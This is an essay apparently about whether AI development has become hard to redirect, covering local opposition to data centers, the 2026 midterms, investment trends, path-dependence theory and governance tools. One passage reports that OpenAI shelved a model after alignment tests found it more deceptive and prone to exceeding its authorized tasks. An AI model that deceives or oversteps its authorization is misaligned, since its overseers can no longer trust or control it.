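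The demand for AI is real, and I don't think the inevitability argument can explain most of it. But usefulness doesn't settle who should pay for a substation, whether a state should give up sales tax revenue, or how quickly companies should build. Companies are also building for demand they expect several years from now, so their forecasts matter as well as current demand. AI Now's argument is more convincing about the pace of growth and the public support for it than about whether people would use AI at all.

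### Electricity bills

Many disputes over data centers are about electricity prices. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states, pays power plants to be available when customers need them. Its independent monitor estimated that existing and expected data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for the year that began in June 2025. Other customers share that cost through their bills.

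Data centers don't always raise electricity prices. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that average prices tended to rise less in states where consumption grew faster. This is probably because more customers share the cost of existing equipment, which also helped Chicago's utilities a century ago. The benefit can disappear once the utility has to build expensive new plants and lines.

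Voters have punished officials for higher bills. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission in 2025 and a third in 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. In Virginia, GZERO Media reported, Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 race for governor after promising to make data centers "pay their fair share" for electricity. Making data centers pay more would still allow many to be built, and could make them more popular.

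### Unions on both sides

Construction unions generally support data centers because their members build them. Unions whose members might have to compete with AI have mostly tried to control how employers use it. Video game performers ended a nearly year-long strike in 2025 with a contract that requires their consent before a company makes a digital copy of them. California unions backed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. These efforts could change how companies use AI, but they do little to slow data center construction.

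### Towns that refuse

In a May 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026).

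Those counts include delays. The climate company Relae counts only projects that opposition stopped, and found 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally rejected seven of these 16 and ruled out four more by changing their zoning, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

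Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put that quarter's cancellations at about $130 billion, twice as much. Heatmap thinks its figure is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost.

The largest technology companies expected to invest over $800 billion in 2026. Project cancellations don't show that opponents stopped a third of that investment, because a canceled project's cost would have been spread over several years and some proposals would have failed anyway for lack of electricity, money or tenants. Heatmap found that developers canceled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026, but that rate may not hold for all projects, since residents may organize where they think they can win.

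Residents also have to know about a project before they can oppose it. Miklian found that counties with no recorded opposition tended to have weaker local media. People there may not have learned of the plans in time, or they may have objected without anyone reporting it.

### Stopped, or moved somewhere else

A canceled project may reappear in another county. CoStar reports that developers increasingly propose large AI projects on county land outside city limits, where they can avoid city council votes. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* describes delays that push developers toward friendlier places. The trackers count the cancellation but generally don't follow the developer to the next site, so their totals don't measure how much computing power opponents have prevented.

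| Form of resistance | Example | What the developer can do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A city rejects a project | San Marcos, Texas, turned down a $1.5 billion campus | Apply in another city or county |
| A court cancels an approval | Virginia courts voided rezonings for the Digital Gateway project | Ask the county to start again, or move |
| Residents demand a smaller project | Kevin O'Leary promised to halve a 40,000-acre campus in Utah | Build the rest elsewhere |
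| A state pauses large projects | New York's pause covers projects over 50 megawatts | Wait, build smaller or change states |
| A state ends a tax break | Maine removed its incentives | Pay more, or change states |

Data Center Frontier's *When Buildability Breaks* explains that the courts ruled against the Digital Gateway project because Prince William County had published its public notices at the wrong intervals and held a hearing too soon. The courts did not object to data centers themselves. A procedural ruling like this can stop a project for years without changing the rules for the next one.

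Opposition can also have increasing returns, because a data center project becomes harder to move as more places refuse. In the earlier example, a county had reason to accept a data center because it expected a neighbor to do so. Once several neighbors have moratoriums, refusing is more likely to stop the project, so the county has more reason to refuse. Experienced campaigners can also help the next town.

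State action closes more sites at once. According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), New York became the first state with a data center moratorium in July 2026, when more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centers, were waiting for grid connections there. The pause lasts up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), so a developer could wait it out.

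Texas matters more because so many developers have gone there. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered the state's grid operator and utility commission to audit every data center that wanted to connect to the grid before approving more (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). About 300 large projects could face delays, but the order leaves out many others (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*).

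A developer who gives up on the United States might build in the Persian Gulf or Southeast Asia. That would relieve American towns but might not reduce the world's computing power. Moving would take time, and American export rules limit which chips can go where. Local opposition has so far had a clearer effect on where and when companies build than on how much they will eventually build.

### The November 2026 midterms

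In November 2026, voters sided against the data center industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Miklian counts 42 measures and says the industry lost them all. Ten Ohio cities and villages amended their charters to restrict large data centers, some with over 70% of the vote. Opponents were already well organized in these places, but the results are still the clearest electoral evidence because the question was about data centers and little else.

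The congressional results are harder to interpret. The most Leading the Future spent on any competitive general election was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Tomorrow Together, a group that supports regulating AI and data centers, won all six races in which it spent money, according to *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

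Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "AI boosters" on its scorecard. But Democrats won easily almost everywhere, and Republicans in Congress support data centers much more than Democrats do. Many boosters would therefore have lost even if no voter had cared about AI. A fairer test would compare boosters with AI skeptics from the same party in similar districts.

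In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more people cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI didn't decide most people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim also thinks industry groups did badly and pro-safety groups did well, which could make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money.

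The industry's opponents outspent it. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports $44.4 million of spending by super PACs that favor safety rules or restrictions on data centers, and $27.9 million by those that favor light regulation. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

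Public First, a pro-safety network, spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores in a June primary for a New York House seat, but he lost to Micah Lasher. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future, the industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not gain the industry network an ally.

Public First gets significant funding from Anthropic, which is building larger AI systems. Public First disagrees with Leading the Future mainly about safeguards, while many people who vote against data centers don't want them built at all. A law requiring safety tests would satisfy Public First but wouldn't address those voters' objection.

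The election may affect construction first. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of planned American data center capacity. The incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine have all called for some kind of pause. They will face the same pressures as their predecessors, including from towns that want the jobs. In Maine, Hannah Pingree may have to decide whether a moratorium should exempt projects like the one in Jay.

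## When did AI become hard to redirect?

In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, the economists Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) used Hughes's categories to judge how settled AI was a year and a half before ChatGPT. They dated the current system from 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, and placed it between the innovation phase and the phase of growth, competition and consolidation. They thought AI already had significant momentum because investors, governments and journalists expected so much of it.

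The form AI would take was still unsettled. A few large companies might control every part of it, or many small ones might share it. Most of the computing might happen in large data centers, or in phones, cars and other devices. Vannuccini and Prytkova urged policymakers to identify where AI's development could still go different ways before it had too much momentum to correct.

### How the 2021 expectations turned out

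Vannuccini and Prytkova expected high costs and technical interrelatedness to cause "hard lock-ins" in chips and software. This mostly happened, though the biggest developers have since found ways to use chips other than Nvidia's. They also feared that large companies and large data centers would become dominant, which happened as well.

Some of its other expectations were wrong. It treated a new "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, as plausible. It also described AI programs as limited to single tasks, such as recognizing images, whereas one language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions.

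Vannuccini and Prytkova doubted that AI would become pervasive. In a US government survey covering 2017, fewer than 3% of firms were using or testing machine learning. More than a billion people now use AI, but the two researchers' distinction still matters: a technology can have many uses without being essential to most industries.

They were right that increasing model size brings diminishing returns, but their measure of productivity overstated the problem. They plotted the accuracy of image and language models against the number of parameters and found that each further gain required many more parameters, a pattern that scaling laws also show. But they measured a model's productivity as its accuracy divided by its parameters, which makes large models look worse than they are. If a model with 100 million parameters gets 80% of answers right and one with a billion gets 88%, the larger model's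 accuracy per parameter is 89% lower, even though it makes 40% fewer mistakes. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, this ratio has to fall as fairly accurate models grow, however useful the extra accuracy is.

In the paper, two economists look for forks in AI's path. They mention GPT-3, released the year before, as an example of how quickly models were growing, and their main concern is that this growth may be inefficient. GPT-3 now looks like one of the main forks.

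### What each event made costly to undo

One way to compare possible turning points is to ask what it would have cost to reverse each one soon afterwards.

| Date | Event | What reversing it would have cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | AlexNet's success with a neural network on graphics chips | Very little, since most image-recognition experts still used other methods |
| 2017 | Google researchers' paper on the transformer | Very little, since their largest model had trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs |
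| 2020 | Scaling laws and GPT-3 | Several million dollars of computing and one company's strategy |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | The new habits of millions of users, and soon the plans of OpenAI's rivals |
| 2023–2026 | Contracts for chips, buildings and power | By late 2026, a large part of $3 trillion in promised payments |

The historian Alex Roland compares a new technology to an open door (Jedlička, 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*). Inventors open the door, but other people decide whether to go through it. AlexNet and the transformer opened such doors. In 2017 the transformer was a promising way to translate between languages, and a developer who ignored it had lost nothing yet. Companies gradually became committed to it as they put it into products. Google, for example, began using a transformer called BERT in its search engine in 2019.

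Scaling laws and GPT-3 gave companies a reason to spend much more, but few did so immediately. In the quarter ending just before ChatGPT's launch, Nvidia's data center revenue was about $3.8 billion. Four years later, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion, 28 times as much. So companies bought most of today's AI equipment after ChatGPT had shown them how many people wanted to use AI.

People also began to defend the course they were on. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Many of those employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees and an investor had acted together to protect something they had a stake in, which is the kind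 of evidence Hughes looked for in his study of IG Farben. But the board had not said it wanted to slow AI down, so its defeat doesn't show that a board would fail if it tried to.

The largest financial commitments came later still, about two or three years after ChatGPT's launch. According to Fitzgerald's figures, by September 2026 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had spent over $2 trillion on capital projects in their entire histories, about a quarter of it in the previous nine months.

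### Separate dates for growth, pace and form

AI's growth probably became hard to stop in 2023. Before ChatGPT, the most ambitious language models depended on a few laboratories and their backers, and a couple of disappointing years might have ended the funding. By the end of 2023, several of the world's richest companies were competing to meet clear customer demand. If one had withdrawn, the others would have had more to gain by staying.

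The pace of AI has never become fixed in the same way. Progress sped up in 2024 when developers introduced reasoning models, which required neither new buildings nor a new kind of chip. A shortage of chips, credit or building permits can slow it almost as quickly.

AI's form has no single date, because each layer became costly to change at a different time.

| Layer | What became costly to change, and when |
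| --- | --- |
| Power and buildings | Sites, leases and grid connections, mostly from 2023 to 2026 |
| Chips | Reliance on fast matrix multiplication, during the 2010s |
| Software | CUDA and the tools built on it, during the 2010s, especially for small developers |
| Model designs | The transformer, from about 2018 to 2020, though full attention in every layer is already giving way |
| Models | Nothing for long, because developers keep replacing them |
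| Interfaces | Chat from late 2022, and the shared message format from 2023 |

The earliest commitments cost the least at the time. Researchers chose matrix multiplication when a project needed only a few chips, and that choice has outlasted several generations of equipment. Commitments to buildings are the most recent and the most expensive, but owners can run a different kind of model in them. A policymaker who waited for large investments before looking for chances to change AI's direction could still have influenced where companies built, but would have had little say over the kind of computing they built for.

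### Why turning points look clearer afterwards

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He had told some of them beforehand that a particular outcome had occurred. They rated that outcome as more likely than other readers did, even when it was false.

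Arthur's race between two technologies shows how this can produce a false turning point. Suppose technology A has won. A historian can find the last time A and B were level and call the next adoption decisive, because A led from then on. But that adoption raised A's chance of winning only from 50% to 52% (22/42), and nobody at the time could have known that B would never catch up. Technologies that reach a lead of 10 still lose 26% of the time, but a history of the winners leaves those cases out.

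Several apparent turning points in AI did not set its long-term direction. In 1982, Japan's government began a ten-year project to build computers for rule-based AI, and American companies were soon selling Lisp machines, which were designed for similar work. By 1985, the hardware, money and skills devoted to rule-based AI could have seemed to commit the field to it, but the market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, people could reasonably expect the next great advances to come from programs that learned by playing games. Reinforcement learning did become important again, but as a way to improve language models.

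People can make a similar mistake by extending the current trend into the future. Jedlička criticizes scenarios in which AI gradually takes power away from people with little resistance. These scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that limits it, such as organized opposition. Jedlička expects AI's path to branch and perhaps reverse. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how strong the opposition will be, but it appeared in August 2026, three months before American voters approved dozens of local restrictions on data centers.

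### What a shock can test

Because hindsight is unreliable, a better test of momentum is what people do when conditions turn against them. A system with momentum should keep its course under pressure. But a system that is still making money should too, so persistence alone doesn't prove momentum.

Suppose a company has spent $6 billion on a $10 billion data center, and then cuts its forecast of what the center will earn above running costs from $12 billion to $7 billion. It should still finish the building, because spending another $4 billion will bring in $7 billion, but it should not start a second one, which would cost $10 billion and bring in the same $7 billion. If it starts one anyway, it must have some reason other than that building's profits, such as fear of losing customers to a rival or a wish to protect the reputations of executives who backed the plan.

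If the forecast had fallen only to $11 billion, a second data center would still be profitable, so starting it would be weak evidence of momentum. The most informative cases are therefore new commitments that companies make after their own expectations have fallen.

### DeepSeek's cheap model

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek charged about $2 per million tokens of output, compared with OpenAI's $60. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million in computing, which was surprisingly low even though it excluded earlier research and experiments. On January 27, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or almost $600 billion, because investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips.

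The companies buying those chips kept spending. In February, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion in 2025, and by October it had raised that to $91–93 billion. Three days before the crash, Meta had said it would spend $60–65 billion, and it later raised the total to at least $70 billion. Nvidia's shares reached a new high in June.

This is strong evidence that one efficient model could not stop AI's growth, but only weakly supports the idea of momentum. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that people would use much more AI as it became cheaper. If other executives agreed, DeepSeek may have raised their forecasts, and they were not persisting despite a loss.

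DeepSeek had a clearer effect on how AI models were trained and released. Other laboratories studied its published training methods, and in August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight large language models since 2019. The industry adopted the new methods and kept building data centers.

### The share fall of late 2026

The trouble in 2026 began with lenders. Parekh (2026) reports in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that companies worldwide raised $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and only $23 billion in September. Monthly totals can be erratic, but data center developers also complained that borrowing had become harder.

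Shareholders were the next to worry about AI spending. At the end of October, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all said they would keep spending heavily, and their shares fell, according to *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) linked these fears to a $1 trillion fall in the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies.

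The sharpest drop came on November 5, two days after the midterm elections. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq Composite 5.5%, leaving the Nasdaq about 12% below its October record (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Suppliers fell much more than their customers. During the day, AMD and the memory maker Micron were down about 14% and Nvidia 8%, but Microsoft only 2.8% (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Investors seem to have expected less construction, but not necessarily less use of AI.

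The four largest spenders gave their latest forecasts before November 5, so those forecasts can't show how they reacted. The companies normally update their forecasts in late January. Until then, the best evidence comes from suppliers and analysts, and it is mixed.

On November 17, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Its founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive over a personal scandal only days earlier. The company's orders evidently did not depend on one system builder, at least in the short run, though customers may have placed many of them before the election.

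Analysts became more cautious. Dan Ives, who is usually bullish, moved his forecast for the peak in technology companies' capital spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027. He also estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States would be dropped.

In December, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. It now expects them to spend $755 billion through 2030, down from $1.27 trillion, according to 蕃新聞's *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence also cut its data center spending forecasts by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon, partly because of the election.

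Bloomberg Intelligence expects neoclouds and the large cloud companies to increase their spending by about 40% in 2027 and by less than 10% in 2028. If the four largest companies followed that pattern, their spending would rise from about $730 billion in 2026 to $1.02 trillion in 2027 and roughly $1.1 trillion in 2028. This forecast is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's. For its revenue to grow by 75% while its customers' spending grows by 40%, Nvidia would need a larger share of that spending or many other customers.

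### Momentum or profit?

Much of the continued spending can be explained without momentum, because customers want more computing power than they can get. In November, CoreWeave said it was largely sold out through 2027 and that prices for its older Nvidia chips had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). Oracle reported in September that its GPUs were in use 97.9% of the time and that customers were renewing expiring contracts at prices 20% higher.

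High demand doesn't guarantee a profit, though. CoreWeave lost $1.27 per share in the same quarter, partly because it has borrowed so much. The research firm Gartner expects spending on AI data centers to far exceed their revenue through 2030 (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*). Companies may be persisting with a bad investment, but the same gap could appear in a healthy, fast-growing industry, because a data center that opens in 2029 will earn most of its revenue after 2030.

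Neoclouds and the largest companies face the same demand, but Bloomberg Intelligence cut its neocloud forecast by about 40% and its Amazon forecast by only 2%. Its analysts blame difficulties with construction, permits and financing. Companies that rely on lenders have to slow down when credit becomes expensive, however committed they are, while Amazon can draw on profits from its other businesses. This suggests that access to money explains who keeps building better than momentum does. Unequal access to money could also change AI's form by leaving the largest companies with a bigger share of the computing power.

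Companies also began to change how and where they build. Hess (2026) reports in *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* that, after the election, Nvidia turned toward refitting small existing facilities and OpenAI promised to protect communities from strains on their resources. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every large cloud company was considering building outside the United States.

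A clearer test may come in 2027. *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (金融界, 2026) cites a November 5 Jefferies report that investors were demanding higher returns for the risk of lending to companies. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the bank, thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. If the largest companies still start new data centers while credit stays tight and rental prices fall, profit will be a less convincing explanation for the spending. If they cut back within a few months, their plans had less momentum than the size of those plans suggested.

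### When companies hold themselves back

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up something they could have had. These decisions are a more direct test of commitment than a market crash, because neither company had run out of money or customers.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

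OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and its rivals were still releasing theirs, so the decision is good evidence that a developer can abandon a finished model even in a race. Holding back may have been in OpenAI's interest, since users could keep the older models in the meantime and a deceptive model might have harmed the company. But the decision had little effect on the industry's pace, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

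Anthropic's delay affected an earlier stage of development. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, so Anthropic's chips did not have to sit idle. The company's contracts may commit it to paying for computing power, but not to starting a training run on a particular day.

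The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of this six-week delay in December 2026. Its median estimate was that dangerous AI capabilities would arrive two to three days later, which is 5% to 7% of the delay.

A long delay at one company may have little effect on when a dangerous capability first arrives. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-five chance of being the first company to develop the capability, and the delay sets it back by only 12 days because its researchers keep working. In four cases out of five, another company develops it first and the delay makes no difference. On average, the capability arrives at most 2.4 days later (12 ÷ 5).

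These numbers are invented, and the group's own estimate depends on assumptions about research that nobody can check yet. But the reasoning shows the difference between one company's commitment and the whole industry's. Anthropic could change its schedule with one decision while its competitors and its own researchers kept the industry moving at nearly the same pace. The leading developers have not tried delaying all at once, which would be a much stronger test of AI's momentum.

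## Where governance still has leverage

When one AI company slows down, its rivals can carry on, but a government can set terms for all of them. Governments often act too late, though. The best-known explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow".

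*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of leaded gasoline. Later, everyone could see the damage, but too much else depended on the car for governments to change it easily.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their economic and social lives. The same process makes the technology hard to remove.

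### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting could solve the problem, so he advised people to choose options they could correct. A decision is easy to correct if people would discover a mistake quickly, suffer little from it in the meantime and pay little to reverse it. His case studies included high-rise housing, nuclear power and the space shuttle. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists four warning signs he drew from them: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. All four apply to a giant data center with its own power plant, but none apply to running a downloaded model on a rented server.

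Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in electricity planning. Planners fear shortages more than waste, so they forecast fast growth in demand and build enough to meet it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, which seems to confirm the forecast. AI companies reason similarly. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk than overinvesting.

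Croy objects that correctability costs money and nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. A car company in 1908 couldn't have budgeted for air pollution monitoring, because it didn't know there would be anything to monitor. If the mistakes turn out to be trivial, the money is wasted. Croy would instead develop a variety of options, make sure some are easy to correct, and narrow the choice as knowledge improves.

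This objection is strongest for a completely new technology. Officials in 2026 know far more about AI than anyone knew about cars in 1908. They know, for example, how much electricity data centers use and which companies control the chips, so they can estimate the price of some kinds of flexibility even though they can't predict what future models will do.

### Narrow windows, blind giants and angry orphans

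In 1987, Paul David, the economist who wrote about QWERTY, described three problems for governments, one of which is that the window for effective policy is narrow. In Arthur's race between two technologies, a small subsidy can change the winner only while the race is close, and the race may be over before a legislature finishes debating.

David called governments "blind giants" because they have the most power over a technology when they know the least about it. His "angry orphans" are the people left with a losing technology. *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors* (Greenstein, 1994) explains that they can lose even if their equipment works perfectly, because others stop making products for it. A government that reverses an earlier choice creates orphans who may demand compensation or fight the change. A rule that made today's AI chips obsolete would make orphans of the neoclouds that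 borrowed to buy them, and of their lenders.

David suggested that governments could "try to delay the market from committing" until they and everyone else knew more.

### Why acting early can backfire

In *Standards battles and public policy*, Cabral and Kretschmer tested this advice by adding a policymaker to Arthur's race. The policymaker knows that most people would prefer one of the technologies on its merits, but doesn't know which one. A technology's lead is some evidence of its quality, but it could also be due to luck.

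A policymaker who cares only about current users should support the leading technology immediately, because each new adopter of it benefits more people. One who cares only about future users should wait until the last moment before lock-in, then buy enough of the trailing technology to close half the gap. In the race described earlier, this means waiting until A leads by 20, one adopter short of certain victory, and then buying ten units of B. For policymakers between these extremes, the best policy may be to do nothing.

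In practice, officials can't see how close a market is to lock-in, so if they wait for the last moment, they may miss it. But "act early" is incomplete advice, because in the model the right time to act depends on how long the choice will matter. Cabral and Kretschmer contrast color television, which people were sure to use for decades, with digital audio tape, which better storage devices would soon replace. In AI, a government has less reason to worry about which chip wins this year than about rules for the electricity grid.

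Mobile phones show what regulators can gain by setting a standard early and by letting technologies compete. For the second generation of phones, European authorities required a single standard early, while American regulators let companies compete. Europeans adopted the phones faster and could use them in more places. These differences later faded, and the next generation's standards on both continents used CDMA, the technology that had survived competition in the United States.

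An early rule can also lock in a mistake, as Parliament's limits on London's electricity network did. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that the Act will be hard to amend and may commit European institutions to an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's main requirements before they took effect. So amendment is possible, though postponing a rule is probably easier than redesigning it.

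Technical thresholds become outdated particularly quickly. California's 2025 AI safety law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer can match a 10^26-operation model two years later with about 3 × 10^24 operations. A state agency must review the law's definitions every year, which makes an outdated threshold easier to correct.

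### Why a mature system can be easier to regulate

American regulators gained control over railroads and electric utilities after both industries were well established, although Collingridge's dilemma suggests that governments lose control as a technology matures. According to Kshirsagar, Congress began regulating railroad rates in 1887, and the limits became effective nearly two decades later. Congress acted to break up the remaining utility combinations in 1935. Regulators could limit what the owners charged without moving any track or rebuilding any power plants. Governments can often change the terms on which people use a system long after its physical form has become too expensive to change.

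A mature industry may also have fewer companies to regulate. In 2012, Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in his bedroom on two graphics chips, so a rule about AI training would have had to cover people working at home. Training a leading model now takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and three companies supply nearly all the fast memory they need. Because the spending that gives AI its momentum passes through these few companies, governments can see it and attach conditions to it.

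This leverage has limits. The same companies can threaten to invest elsewhere, and they know more about their models than regulators do. As algorithms improve, developers can also reach a given level of capability with fewer chips, so controlling chips becomes a less effective way to control that capability.

### Six ways to redirect AI

| Tool | What it changes | When it works best | Who has to cooperate |
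| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions on data centers and power | Where and on what terms companies build | Before a site has its permits and grid connection | Utilities, and places that might accept the project instead |
| Chip controls | Who can get computing power | While the chips have no close substitute | Every country that makes an essential part |
| Public funding | Which alternatives get early development | When an idea needs work that no company will pay for | Researchers, and later private buyers |
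| Government purchasing | Early demand and contract terms | Before agencies depend on a supplier | Agencies that agree on common terms |
| Interoperability and portability | Switching costs | When there is a good rival to switch to | The leading supplier |
| Licensing and testing | Which models companies may train, use or release | Before the company has started using the model | Developers, who hold most of the evidence |

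#### Data centers and power

Officials can attach conditions to permits and grid connections. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut power to new large users in an emergency, which makes it less risky to approve too many of them. Ohio's rule that large data centers must pay for most of the power they request, even if they use less, discourages companies from requesting more than they need. After AEP Ohio introduced the rule, the requests waiting for a connection fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

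Schön and colleagues want governments to go further and require environmental assessments before companies release a model, deploy it on a large scale or greatly expand their infrastructure. The government would weigh the social benefits against the environmental costs. Officials would learn more before construction than they do now, but many of the effects that concern the researchers are hard to quantify, so the result would depend heavily on who weighed them.

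Companies can avoid these conditions by moving or by generating their own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. The conditions also have little influence on what kind of AI companies build, because a grid connection supplies the same power whether the servers run transformer models or something else.

#### Chips

Chip controls work only if the countries that make essential parts act together. The United States got the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, which has made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own advanced chips. The controls fail when buyers smuggle chips, rent them abroad or develop substitutes. Each year of restrictions also gives the substitutes more customers, as Huawei's growth shows, so a government's leverage shrinks over time.

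In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, the legal scholar Shen argues that such measures make the dilemma worse. International law lets governments define national security broadly, and as rivals build separate systems of rules, they learn less from each other about what works. The argument is theoretical, but it identifies a harm that chip sales don't measure.

Governments could also control what chips do instead of who gets them. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would require exported AI chips to be able to verify their location. Because companies replace their chips every few years, a requirement like this could soon cover most of the world's computing power. But it would do little about chips companies already own, and Chinese manufacturers wouldn't have to follow it.

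#### Public money for alternatives

Public funding can help a technology through the stage when it is worse than the leader because few people have worked on it. Cabral and Kretschmer describe how the US Department of Agriculture temporarily supported integrated pest management, one of several competing methods of pest control. Farmers have little reason to use a different method from their neighbors, so integrated pest management stayed dominant after the support ended. Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby judged this the best outcome in a 1996 study.

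Kshirsagar recommends supporting open-weight models through public access to computing power. This would spread control over AI more widely, but if universities use that computing power to train transformers on Nvidia chips, it will reinforce AI's dependence on both. A program meant to reduce that dependence would have to pay for new software and for training runs large enough to compare an unfamiliar design fairly with a transformer. It would also have to publish its failures so that others didn't repeat them.

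Such a program fails if officials keep supporting a design after it has lost fair comparisons, or if they stop at a small prototype. Even a successful design needs a private company to adopt it, because no research budget matches the industry's spending.

#### The government as a customer

A large early order can keep an alternative on the market. In the 1970s, the US Air Force chose McDonnell Douglas over Boeing for an order of about 60 tanker and cargo planes, which helped McDonnell Douglas keep its DC-10 airliner in production. Governments buy too small a share of the world's AI to do this for a leading model, but they can influence contract terms.

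The best time to negotiate is before the first contract. Greenstein notes that suppliers who expect customers to become dependent on them compete by offering new customers low prices. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their AI for $1. Before accepting such an offer, an agency can still demand the right to export its records, instructions and test results. Once its staff have built their work around one model, the agency has less bargaining power.

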